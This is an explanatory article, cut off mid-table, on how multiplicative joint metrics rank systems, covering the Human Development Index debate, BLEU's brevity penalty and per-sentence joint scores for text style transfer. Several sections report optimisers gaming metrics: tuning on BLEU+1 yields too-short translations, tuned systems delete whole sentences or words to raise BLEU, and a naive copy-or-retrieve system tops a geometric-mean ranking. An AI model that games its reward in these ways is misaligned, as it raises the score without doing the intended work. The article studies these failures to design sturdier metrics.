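# Multiplicative joint metrics: why they reward balanced systems and how they are gamed

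## How multiplying scores differs from averaging them

A multiplicative joint metric is a single number made by multiplying several scores together. People who build and compare AI systems use such metrics when one quality is not enough to judge by. For example, a translation has to read well and keep the meaning of the original, and an edited photograph has to show the requested change and leave the rest of the picture alone. A benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing systems, can measure each quality separately, but a ranking requires combining the scores into one number. The usual method is to average them. Multiplying them is an alternative, best known for making the whole score zero if any one score is zero.

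A multiplicative joint metric multiplies separate scores, called components, to get a product score. Most components run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A component that can only be 0 or 1 is called a gate, because a 0 makes the whole product 0.

The choice of rule matters most when an optimiser, such as a training algorithm, a selection procedure or a team in a contest, is searching for a higher score. In reinforcement learning, the optimiser is an algorithm that adjusts a model to increase a number called the reward, which can itself be a product score. An optimiser that cannot improve every component at once will usually give up some of one for a gain in another. Every combining rule sets an exchange rate for that trade, which is how much of one component a system can lose, for a given gain in another, before the combined score falls. If the rate is badly chosen, the optimiser can game the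 metric by raising the combined score without improving, or while harming, what its designers wanted to measure.

### Five ways to combine scores

Suppose we score three text-rewriting systems on fluency, style and faithfulness to the original meaning. System A writes fluently in the right style but loses most of the meaning, so it scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. System B scores 0.6 on all three. System C writes as well as System A but keeps none of the meaning, so it scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.

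| Rule | Formula for components a, b, c | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (a + b + c) / 3 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Product | a × b × c | 0.162 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of a × b × c | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c) | 0.415 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Minimum | the smallest of a, b, c | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is the only rule of the five that a single zero does not bring to zero. On that rule System C, which ignores the meaning of its input, ties with System B. (The harmonic mean strictly has no value when a component is zero, because the formula then divides by zero. The convention is to call it zero, which is also the number it approaches as the component shrinks.)

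The geometric mean of n component scores is the nth root of their product. Taking the root of positive scores preserves their order, so the two rules rank systems identically, but it also returns the score to the scale of the components. For example, five components of 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9, while their product is 0.59, which looks like a poor result. Because the scale of a raw product depends on the number of components, raw products from benchmarks with different numbers of components are not comparable.

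Systems A and B rank in one order in the top row and in the opposite order in the other rows. System A has the higher average, 0.667 to 0.600, but the lower product, 0.162 to 0.216. With its fluency and style at 0.9, System A would need a faithfulness of about 0.27 to match System B's product, while any faithfulness above zero would give it the higher average.

### Why the weakest component counts most

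If P is the product a × b × c, raising a by a small amount d while b and c stay fixed raises P by d × b × c, which equals d × P/a. The same holds for b and c, so an improvement of a given size raises P most when it is made to the smallest component.

System A's product P is 0.162, so raising its faithfulness score by 0.01 adds 0.0081 to P (0.162 / 0.2 × 0.01), while raising its fluency score by 0.01 adds only 0.0018. The average, by contrast, rises by 0.0033 whichever score increases by 0.01.

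Raising any component by 1% multiplies the product by 1.01, so a 1% gain in one component is always worth the same as a 1% gain in another. If System A raises its faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.21, a gain of 5%, its fluency can fall from 0.9 to about 0.857 before the product drops below its original value. A gain of 0.01 in faithfulness therefore offsets a loss of about 0.043 in fluency. With an average, a gain of 0.01 in one component offsets a loss of only 0.01 in the other, whatever the system's scores.

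A product score therefore still allows a loss in one component to be offset by a gain in another, and a loss of a given size lowers the product least when it falls on the strongest component. The product also does not always rank the more even system first. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 multiply to 0.27, which beats 0.5 and 0.5 at 0.25. Only a score of exactly zero cannot be offset, which is a drawback for an optimiser that works by small steps. If one component is zero, improving the others does not raise the product, and if two are zero, improving any single component does not raise it either.

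A measurement error in one score changes the product by the same percentage as it changes that score. If a judge misreads System A's faithfulness by 0.05, the product changes by 25%, while the same error in fluency changes it by less than 6%.

Multiplying scores favours balanced systems when the total is fixed, because the product is then highest when the scores are equal. But real systems rarely trade one quality for another point for point, so whether the most balanced system gets the highest product depends on the shape of the trade-off.

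Suppose the best available systems have scores a and b that satisfy √a + √b = 1. A specialist scores 1 on one metric and 0 on the other, while a balanced system scores 0.25 on both. Maximising the average selects a specialist, whose average is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the balanced system. Maximising the product selects the balanced system, because the product peaks at a = b = 0.25 and is zero for either specialist.

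Now suppose the limit is 4a + b = 1, so that raising a by one point lowers b by four. The product a × (1 − 4a) peaks at a = 0.125 and b = 0.5, where one score is four times the other. A system that scores 0.2 on both gets a product of 0.04, compared with 0.0625 at the peak. At the peak, raising a by 1% lowers b by 1%, so moving in either direction gains nothing. Maximising the product therefore leaves a quality low, but above zero, if it is hard to improve.

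### Scale, offsets and exponents

Components rarely have comparable units, so someone has to map each onto a range such as 0 to 1. Multiplying a component by a constant and adding a constant to it both look harmless, but they have opposite effects on products and averages.

Suppose System D scores 0.8 and 0.2 on two components, and System E scores 0.45 and 0.4. System E wins on the product, 0.18 to 0.16, and System D wins on the average, 0.5 to 0.425. Doubling both systems' second scores doubles both products, so System E stays ahead on the product, but it now also wins on the average, 0.625 to 0.6. Adding 0.5 to both systems' original second scores instead raises both averages by the same amount, so System D stays ahead on the average, but it now also wins on the product, 0.56 to 0.405.

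Offsets of this kind can be hard to spot because they may be built into a component. For example, a similarity score might never fall below 0.6, even for two unrelated texts. In a product, that score can lower a system's total by at most 40%, while a gate in the same formula can reduce it to zero. The gate can therefore affect the ranking much more, even though the formula shows no weights. More generally, a product ranking depends most on the components whose scores differ by large ratios between systems. If similarity ranges from 0.85 to 0.90 across systems, it can change the product by about 6%, while a component that ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 can triple it.

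One remedy is to subtract the floor and rescale what remains to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.6 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.5 and 1 stays at 1. A drop in raw similarity from 1 to 0.8 then halves the product instead of reducing it by a fifth. But if the designer subtracts the lowest score that any system in the test got on a component, the system with that score gets zero overall, even if its work was quite good. Components that can go negative do not belong in a product, since two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

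Exponents let a metric's designer set weights deliberately. In the score a² × b, increasing a by 1% raises the total by about 2%, while increasing b by 1% raises it by 1%. If the two components trade off point for point, with a + b = 1, the plain product peaks at a = 0.5 and the version with the square peaks at a = 2/3. Exponents also change a component's floor. Squaring the similarity score above lowers its minimum from 0.6 to 0.36, so it can now reduce the total by up to 64%. Exponents don't affect gates, because 0 and 1 stay the same under any positive power.

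The arithmetic is the same whether the component scores describe one output or are averages over a test set. However, multiplying the scores for each output and then averaging the products can rank systems differently from multiplying the average scores.

### The Human Development Index

The most thorough public argument about these properties took place outside AI, over the Human Development Index (HDI). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published this country ranking since 1990 as an alternative to ranking countries by income. Its three components, for health, education and income, each measure how far a country has come from a fixed minimum towards a fixed maximum. The index was the arithmetic mean of these components until 2010, when UNDP switched to the geometric mean.

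Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who worked in the office that produces the index, explained the change of formula in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Under the old formula, high achievement in one component made up for low achievement in another at the same rate, however low the second was. They thought some compensation was reasonable because, for example, people with money or schooling can work around a disability. But they also thought that a person needs a basic level of each capability to make use of the rest: "access to education has little relevance to someone who is starving." Many formulas allow partial compensation, and they chose the geometric mean because rescaling a component does not change how countries rank.

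Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011) demonstrated this advantage by comparing Japan and France. Under the arithmetic mean, Japan ranked six places above France, but changing the maximum for life expectancy by ten years reduced that lead by two places, even though neither country's life expectancy had changed. Under the geometric mean, Japan stayed three places above France whatever the maximum, because changing the maximum only multiplies every country's health component by the same constant.

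Changing the minimum has a different effect, because the minimum is an offset. In 2010 the minimum was 20 years for life expectancy and $163 a year for income per person, which entered the index as a logarithm. Klugman and Kovacevic acknowledged that a country at the minimum on any indicator would get an index of zero, and defended the minimums as subsistence levels below which they would not expect a society to survive.

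Zimbabwe was very close to one of them. Its income per person was $176, and *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) cites a calculation that put its income component at about 0.01. With a life expectancy of 47, its health component was about 0.43. Zimbabwe had the lowest index in the world, 0.14, and the Democratic Republic of Congo came next with 0.24. Martin Ravallion's *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* calculates that to close the gap through one component alone, Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling, or an income of $240. This follows from the percentage rule. Raising a geometric mean of three components from 0.14 to 0.24 takes a roughly fivefold rise in their product. The income component would still be tiny after a fivefold rise, but the same rise in the health component would require Zimbabweans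 to outlive the minimum by five times the current 27 years, which is far beyond any human lifespan.

Ravallion objected above all to the rates at which extra income could make up for lost life expectancy in the index. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated how much extra yearly income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

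In Zimbabwe, one more year of life expectancy raised the health component by 3.7%, because life expectancy was 27 years above the minimum. Income was so close to its own minimum that about 50 cents was enough to raise the income component by 3.7% as well. Under an arithmetic mean with the same minima and maxima, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

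Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office, gave UNDP's answer in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the dollar figures don't measure what a life is worth, because the HDI is an index of capabilities and does not claim to measure welfare. He attributed the huge gap between countries to how little extra income adds to capabilities where people are already rich. In a longer version of the reply, he also defended the principle behind the change. He argued that a country should presumably give health more priority after a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic, and that the old formula could not reflect this.

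This is partly true, because income enters the index as a logarithm, as it did before 2010, and that alone makes a year of life worth more dollars in a rich country. But the logarithm accounts for only part of the gap. By Ravallion's figures, income in the richest country was 460 times that in the poorest, and the value of a year of life was over 17,000 times as high. An arithmetic mean with logged income would have given a ratio of about 460. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the multiplication. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, also pointed out that UNDP could hardly call the new formula's exchange rates irrelevant when it had abandoned the old formula because its exchange rate was fixed.

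Klugman and colleagues also defended the HDI by arguing that nobody should try to maximise it. The index leaves out political freedom, equity and sustainability, people value income for reasons other than capabilities, and the data allow only a rough approximation. This defence is fair for a yearly publication meant to start debates, but it would not work for a reward, which an algorithm is meant to maximise.

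Anand objected to a different consequence of the same formula. The gain from a small rise in one component is the product of the others, so the weakest component is the most valuable one to improve within a country. But this also makes an extra year of life count for less in countries where income and schooling are low, and Anand saw no ethical case for that. He also disputed UNDP's statement that changes in any component should not go unnoticed. With components of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the 0.5 to 0.8 moves the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero. He recommended returning to the arithmetic mean.

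Ravallion preferred a middle course, an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. It applies a curve with diminishing returns to each component and then averages the results, so low components get extra weight but a zero does not cancel the rest. How much extra weight they get depends on the curve. With square roots, System A from the table above would still beat System B, 0.782 to 0.775, and System C would score 0.632. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, reaches what seems the fairest verdict on the two approaches, finding that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates, while the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

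UNDP still defines the index as a geometric mean (*HDR25 Technical Notes*, 2025), but it has changed the income minimum. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the minimum is $100, which is lower than any country's income in recent history, and UNDP will revise it if a country comes close. The maximum is now $75,000. With these bounds, Zimbabwe's income of $176 would have given an income component of about 0.085, seven times what it was in 2010.

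## Machine translation: BLEU and translations that came out too short

BLEU is a product score for machine translation, and for many years it was the field's standard automatic measure. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002. It compares a system's translation with one or more professional translations of the same text, called references.

### How BLEU works

BLEU calculates the share of the translation's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It does this separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and each share is called a precision. Papineni (2002) took single-word matches as a sign of adequacy, meaning that the translation conveys the content, and longer matches as a sign of fluency.

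Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its final report on Monday morning." If a system outputs "the the the the", every word occurs in the reference, so a simple count would give a single-word precision of 4/4. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so a sequence can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Since "the" occurs once, the precision falls to 1/4.

Clipping does not stop a system from leaving things out. The output "the committee will publish" has perfect precision at all four lengths, although it omits six of the reference's ten words. Precision depends only on what the system wrote, so a system can raise it by translating just the phrases it is most likely to get right. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the share of the reference that the translation reproduces. But recall is awkward with several references, because a good translation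 does not contain every alternative wording.

BLEU uses length instead. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, the brevity penalty is 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. The full formula multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The four-word output gets a penalty of exp(1 − 10/4), or 0.22, so its BLEU score is also 0.22. Averaging the penalty with the precision would give 0.61. Papineni wrote that the multiplicative penalty "prevents cheating". BLEU has no separate penalty for outputs longer than the reference, because extra words usually lower the precisions.

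### A zero score for a good sentence

Suppose a system translates the same sentence as "The committee will release its final report this Monday morning." Eight of the ten words match and the other two are reasonable choices, but no four-word sequence matches. The four-word precision is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero.

| Sequence length | Matches | Precision | Precision with add-one smoothing |
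|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 of 10 | 0.800 | 9/11 = 0.818 |
| 2 words | 5 of 9 | 0.556 | 6/10 = 0.600 |
| 3 words | 2 of 8 | 0.250 | 3/9 = 0.333 |
| 4 words | 0 of 7 | 0 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Geometric mean | | 0 | 0.378 |

BLEU rarely gives a whole test set a score of zero, because it adds up the matching word sequences and the total word sequences over all sentences before dividing. Single sentences often score zero, and a training algorithm then receives the same score for a partly correct translation as for one with no correct words.

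The common remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of sequences at each length. The resulting score is called BLEU+1. The translation above has the same length as the reference, so its brevity penalty is 1 and its BLEU+1 score is 0.378.

### Tuning on the smoothed score

Statistical translation systems of the time chose among candidate translations by adding up weighted features, such as the wording's probability in the target language and the number of words. Developers tuned the weights to get a high BLEU score on a small set of texts. The standard algorithm, minimum error rate training (MERT), used BLEU for the whole set but could handle only a few weights. Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), which could handle thousands, took pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusted the weights so that the system ranked the better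 one higher. This required a score for each sentence, for which PRO used BLEU+1.

PRO's translations tended to be too short. Moses, a widely used translation toolkit, had an option to run a few rounds of MERT after PRO to correct the length. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) looked for the cause in Arabic–English systems. Its three experiments used a dataset from the US standards institute NIST, a dataset of TED talks from the IWSLT evaluation campaign, and the same TED dataset with the tuning and test texts swapped. On the tuning texts, PRO's output was 1.9%, 4.2% and 4.8% shorter than the references, while MERT's was within 0.5% of the reference length in all three experiments.

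They traced part of the shortfall to the smoothing. Adding a match at each n-gram length amounts to assuming that the reference has one more word and that the translation got it right. But BLEU+1 still calculates the brevity penalty from the reference's real length. The penalty is therefore based on a shorter reference than the precisions are, which makes it too weak relative to them.

The extra match also raises precision more in a short translation. One match among 8 four-word sequences and two among 16 both give a precision of 0.125, but smoothing raises the first to 2/9, or 0.222, and the second only to 3/17, or 0.176. If a system shortens its output and keeps the same share of matches, its precision stays the same under BLEU but rises under BLEU+1. The brevity penalty still lowers its score, but the higher precision offsets part of that loss.

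### The repairs

The most direct fix that Nakov and colleagues tested was to smooth the brevity penalty as well, by counting the reference as one word longer. This reverses the ranking of two translations of the committee sentence. Dropping "this" from the translation raises its BLEU+1 score from 0.378 to 0.379, but with the smoothed penalty it lowers the score from 0.342 to 0.339.

A second repair, called grounding, subtracts the precision score that a translation of the same length would get with no matches. Smoothing puts that score above zero, and it is higher for short translations. The team also tried lengthening the references in proportion to the previous round's shortfall, and "unclipping" the brevity penalty so that it becomes a bonus for translations longer than their references. Finally, they replaced BLEU+1 with a score computed on each sentence together with a running pool of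 other sentences, which approximates BLEU for a whole text.

The table gives output length divided by reference length on the tuning texts. The number in brackets is the change in BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, on the test texts.

| Score used for tuning | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| No smoothing | 0.987 (+0.13) | 0.970 (+0.12) | 0.953 (+0.04) |
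| Grounded precision | 0.986 (+0.17) | 0.975 (+0.14) | 0.967 (+0.30) |
| Smoothed penalty | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| Smoothed penalty and grounded precision | 0.992 (+0.34) | 0.996 (−0.01) | 1.003 (+0.62) |
| Lengthened references | 0.984 (+0.05) | 0.975 (+0.05) | 0.972 (+0.30) |
| Unclipped penalty | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |
| Pooled score | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

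Smoothing the penalty worked well, but this does not prove that smoothing the precisions had caused most of the problem, because adding a word to the reference pushes lengths up whatever made them short. On the swapped IWSLT data, removing the smoothing altogether hardly changed the length, while adding the word nearly closed the gap. This comparison is slightly imperfect because, without smoothing, many sentences score zero and PRO has fewer useful pairs to learn from.

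Scoring sentences one at a time seems to have mattered at least as much. If a translation runs a few words over its reference, its precision usually falls, and a sentence-level score doesn't reward it for making up a shortfall elsewhere. Sentences therefore tend to be slightly short, and the small shortfalls add up. The pooled score removed this bias and brought the total length exactly right. Nakov and colleagues also tried BLEU+1 with MIRA, another tuning algorithm that normally gets the length right, and its output became 1.4% to 2.6% too short. Since that was less than PRO's shortfall, they concluded that the score was the main cause and that PRO's own procedure probably contributed.

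PRO had improved the score it was optimizing. On the NIST tuning texts, its average sentence score was higher with BLEU+1 than with the pooled score (46.20 against 45.83), but BLEU for the whole set was lower (45.65 against 45.83).

The best repair gained only 0.65 BLEU points, a small improvement in quality. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, estimated that two systems need to differ by about 3 points before there is an 80% chance that human raters will find a significant difference in the same direction. Their estimate comes from newer systems and other languages, but it suggests that few readers would have noticed the repair. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, noted that PRO can also produce pathologically long translations.

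### When long sentences make up for short ones

Calculating the brevity penalty over a whole test set avoids the bias towards short sentences, but it lets a system make up for missing translations by writing longer ones elsewhere. Suppose a test set has 100 sentences whose references are 20 words each, or 2,000 words in total. A system that translates 91 of them with 22 words each writes 2,002 words, so it can leave the other nine blank without any brevity penalty.

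In 2008 Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues showed in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* that real systems could exploit this. They let a Chinese–English system delete whole sentences and tuned it for BLEU. It deleted sentences containing 8.6% of the test set's words, and its BLEU score went from 39.3 to 39.1, not a significant change. When they let it delete individual words instead, BLEU rose significantly, to 40.1. Some of those deletions were harmless, since Chinese has particles with no English counterpart, but others lost content that the system could translate. One headline about urban construction attracting foreign investment in Qinghai came out as "become new foreign investment hotspot".

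The same trade can occur between types of text. Chiang and colleagues tuned one Arabic–English system for news, one for web text and one for a mixture of the two. Each specialised system beat the mixed system on its own type of text, by 51.1 to 47.9 BLEU on news and 16.8 to 16.3 on web text. On the two types together, the mixed system won by 31.5 to 30.4. Its news translations were 14% longer than the references and its web translations 13% shorter, so it wrote more words where they were likely to match and fewer where they were not. The brevity penalty was small because the total length was only 3% short.

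It also made a common significance test unreliable. The test swaps one system's sentences into the other's output, one at a time, and checks whether the overall BLEU score rises. If the rest of the output is slightly too long, a single short sentence incurs no length penalty, even though a full set of them would. When the test compared two versions of one system, each came out significantly better than the other.

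Chiang and colleagues proposed a strict brevity penalty, which counts each sentence's length only up to the length of its reference before adding up the total. Extra words in one sentence then cannot make up for missing words in another. Under this penalty, the system that deleted sentences scored 34.5, and the system without deletions scored 36.9. When they tuned the system on the strict score, it deleted almost no sentences. The specialised systems also scored higher on the combined texts, by 29.5 to 29.3. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) used the strict penalty in a Chinese evaluation campaign and found that it solved the problem there too.

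Word deletion was harder to stop. After tuning on the strict score, the system still deleted 5% of the words in the test set, down from 7.7%, although the deletions no longer raised its score significantly. Within a sentence, leaving out a difficult phrase can still raise the precisions enough to offset the penalty.

The pooled score that Nakov and colleagues tested has the weakness that the strict penalty was meant to fix. The overall length ratio can be 1.000 even when some sentences are too long and others too short.

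### BLEU in 2025 and 2026

BLEU is now mainly a baseline for judging newer metrics, though it also serves as a similarity measure in tasks such as style transfer. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison of systems and bases its official ranking on human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers published before the human results were available, averaged scores from learned metrics and from language models acting as judges. It warned that such a ranking may favour systems that use automatic metrics to select their output.

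BLEU agreed with human judgments better than it had in recent years. Lavie and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with those judgments in 14 language pairs. BLEU averaged 0.657, ahead of two neural networks trained on human ratings, COMET-22 at 0.624 and MetricX-25 at 0.621. The best entry, which prompts OpenAI's o3 model, reached 0.698. The organisers could not fully explain the result, and the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years. Part of the reason seems to be that developers now tune their systems on metrics like COMET instead of BLEU. When Lavie and colleagues left out the translation systems probably tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with humans on the ranking of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77.

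Most newer metrics do not multiply components. COMET and MetricX predict a single score directly. One WMT25 entry has a language model rate seven aspects of a translation, such as accuracy and fluency, but the model then generates the overall score itself, so no fixed formula combines the seven ratings. chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, are the most similar to a product. Both combine precision and recall in a type of harmonic mean, so a zero on either gives a zero overall.

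Scores based on marked errors are additive. WMT (2026) starts from 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, stopping at zero. Four minor errors therefore lower the score as much as one major error, however good or bad the rest of the translation is. The one exception is that a single major error covering the whole segment sets the score to zero, which works like a gate.

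## Text style transfer: multiplying averages or multiplying sentence by sentence

Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. For example, one system turned the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" into the Shakespearean "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?" *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) lists possible uses such as making emails more polite, hiding who wrote a text and adjusting its reading difficulty. Researchers rarely have pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two styles, so most systems learn from a separate collection of text in each style.

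Researchers judge text style transfer on style accuracy, similarity and fluency. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey of 97 papers around these three components. Style accuracy is usually the share of outputs that a classifier trained to recognise styles assigns to the target style. Similarity measures how much of the original meaning survives, and fluency measures whether the output is natural and grammatical.

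### Why the components pull against each other

Two trivial strategies each do well on two of the three components. A system that copies its input keeps the meaning and the fluency but doesn't change the style. A system that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" produces fluent text in Shakespeare's style but loses the input's meaning. Real systems tend to fall in between, because the more words they change, the more chances they have to change the meaning.

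The balance between style and meaning can also depend on when training stops. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, trained a system to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones. (Some researchers don't count this as style transfer, because it changes what the sentence claims.) Early in training, style accuracy was 0.87 and similarity was 0.65, and the system rewrote a complaint about a host who left without a word as "the food is the best and the food is the". Much later, similarity had risen to 0.81, but accuracy had fallen to 0.58.

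Comparing outputs with human rewrites can reward leaving the input unchanged. On the same kind of reviews, Pang found that untouched input sentences got a BLEU score of 31.4 against the human versions, while the best system got 22.5, even though only 2.4% of the untouched sentences had the right style.

### Thresholds before multiplying

One early way to get a single score was to average style accuracy and similarity separately over the test set, then take the geometric mean of the two averages. Pang called this choice arbitrary. Style accuracy might range from 0.4 to 0.6 on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another, so equal percentage changes do not represent equal improvements, though a geometric mean treats them alike.

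Pang and Gimpel had already proposed subtracting a threshold from each component before multiplying. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. With accuracy and similarity on a scale from 0 to 100, and any negative factor set to zero, their score was the cube root of

(accuracy − 63) × (similarity − 71) × min(97 − perplexity, perplexity + 37)

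The last factor peaks at a perplexity of 30 and falls on either side. It is designed to penalise very low perplexities as well as high ones, because a string of common words can be highly probable and still mean nothing.

To set the thresholds, they asked people which of two outputs was better and fitted the formula to the answers. The resulting score agreed with 86% of 300 human choices. They seem to have fitted the formula to these same choices, so agreement on new pairs may be lower.

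The thresholds make a large difference. On the restaurant reviews, the baseline and the best system had the same style accuracy, 81.8, but the baseline's similarity was 71.9 and the best system's was 80.5, which is 12% higher. Subtracting the threshold of 71 leaves similarity factors of 0.9 and 9.5, more than a tenfold gap, and the final scores are 10.0 and 22.8. A system with a similarity of 70.9 would have scored zero, although few readers could have told its output from the baseline's. Pang recommended fitting new thresholds for each dataset.

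Although Pang and Gimpel wrote their formula for a single sentence, the scores they report follow from averages over the test set. Their thresholds correct the scale of each component but do not show whether a system achieved its style accuracy and similarity on the same sentences.

### A system that does no rewriting

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 earlier papers. Only ten measured fluency, and only five combined the component scores into one number. Only three combined them for each sentence and reported the result as an absolute score, and all three relied on human ratings to do it.

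They then built a deliberately naive system that copies its input with a fixed probability and otherwise returns a random sentence from the target-style collection. They tuned the copying probability on separate data, settling on 40% for a dataset of formal and informal English and 50% for one of Shakespeare's lines and their modern versions.

Krishna and colleagues compared their own system, STRAP, with two leading systems, UNMT and DLSM. UNMT adapts methods from machine translation, and DLSM treats the missing version of each sentence as a hidden variable. STRAP first paraphrases the input to remove its style, then passes the paraphrase to a model trained to rewrite such paraphrases in the target style. The results on the formality data, scored out of 100, were as follows.

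| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | Per-item product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Naive system | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

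(Copying gets a similarity of 80.1 and not 100 because the comparison is with a human rewrite of the input.)

On the geometric mean of averages, the naive system narrowly beats both rivals without rewriting any sentences, but on the Shakespeare data it beats only UNMT (51.6 to 50.8) and loses to DLSM (53.5).

The last column contains the score that Krishna and colleagues proposed instead. It uses per-item multiplication, which means multiplying the components for each sentence first and averaging the products afterwards:

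J = average over all sentences of (style accuracy × similarity × fluency)

Classifiers mark each sentence as pass or fail for style accuracy and fluency, while similarity is scored on a continuous scale. A copied sentence nearly always fails on style, and a random one has little similarity to the input, so the naive system's score falls to 7.3. On the Shakespeare data it scored 4.1, compared with 14.6 for UNMT, 16.3 for DLSM and 34.7 for STRAP.

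STRAP came first under both methods, but the new score widened its lead and changed the naive system's position. Human ratings supported the wider gap. Krishna and colleagues had three people judge each of 150 outputs per system. These raters accepted 76% of STRAP's formality outputs as paraphrases of the input, compared with fewer than a quarter of its rivals'. When human judgments of meaning and grammar replaced the automatic ones, STRAP's joint score was 41.3 and DLSM's was 10.0. The style scores still came from the classifier, because untrained raters are not familiar with the styles.

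### Where the gap comes from

The difference between the two methods is a covariance. The covariance of A and B is the average of (A − mean of A) × (B − mean of B). It is positive if A and B tend to be high on the same sentences and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Multiplying out the brackets gives

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B)

where E means the average over the test set. The left side is what per-item multiplication measures, and E[A] × E[B] is what multiplying averages measures.

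Suppose three systems each score an average of 0.5 on style and 0.5 on similarity, but in different ways.

| Scores (style, similarity) | Product of averages | Covariance | Average of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the outputs (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Every output (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half the outputs (1, 1), half (0, 0) | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |

The first system never produces a usable sentence and the third produces one half the time, but their averages are identical.

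With a third component C, applying the same rule twice gives

E[ABC] = E[A] × E[B] × E[C] + E[C] × Cov(A, B) + Cov(AB, C)

The naive system closely resembles the first row of the table. Its product of averages on the formality data is 0.589 × 0.389 × 0.891, or 20.4 out of 100, which is almost the same as UNMT's 20.2. Since it copied about 40% of the time, we can work out from the averages that its retrieved sentences passed the style gate about 95% of the time and had a similarity of about 0.11. The covariance between style and similarity is then

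0.4 × 0.6 × (0.052 − 0.947) × (0.801 − 0.114) = −0.148

Fluency is nearly the same for copied and retrieved sentences, so the last term is close to zero. Adding the covariance to 0.589 × 0.389 and multiplying by the fluency of 0.891 gives 7.3 out of 100, the score Krishna and colleagues reported. UNMT's per-item score of 20.0 is almost equal to its product of averages, so its style and meaning scores were roughly uncorrelated across sentences.

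In the same figures, mixing two bad strategies raises the geometric mean of averages. Copying alone scores 33.3 and retrieval alone would score about 46, but the mixture scores 58.9. Under per-item multiplication, a mixture always scores the weighted average of its parts, so a system cannot gain by copying some sentences and using retrieval for others. Copying alone scores 4.2, retrieval alone would score about 9.4, and the mixture scores 7.3. BLEU's strict brevity penalty rests on a similar principle.

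Negative covariance also occurs in real systems when the task is hard. Krishna and colleagues trained all three systems to convert between Shakespeare and modern tweets. The product of UNMT's averages was 6.0, but its per-item score was 4.4. For DLSM, the figures were 4.2 and 2.0. Both systems often produced phrases typical of the target style but unrelated to the input.

### Trades that remain possible

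Multiplying sentence by sentence stops a system from making up for one sentence with another, but the system can still trade one quality for another overall. Because two of the components are gates, J equals the share of sentences that pass both gates multiplied by the average similarity of those sentences. A system can therefore raise J despite lower similarity if enough additional sentences pass.

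STRAP has a setting that controls this trade-off. STRAP writes one word at a time. At a setting of 0 it always takes the most probable next word, and at higher settings it picks at random from a larger pool of probable words. More randomness makes the wording more varied and more typical of the target style, but causes more errors.

| Data | Setting | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J |
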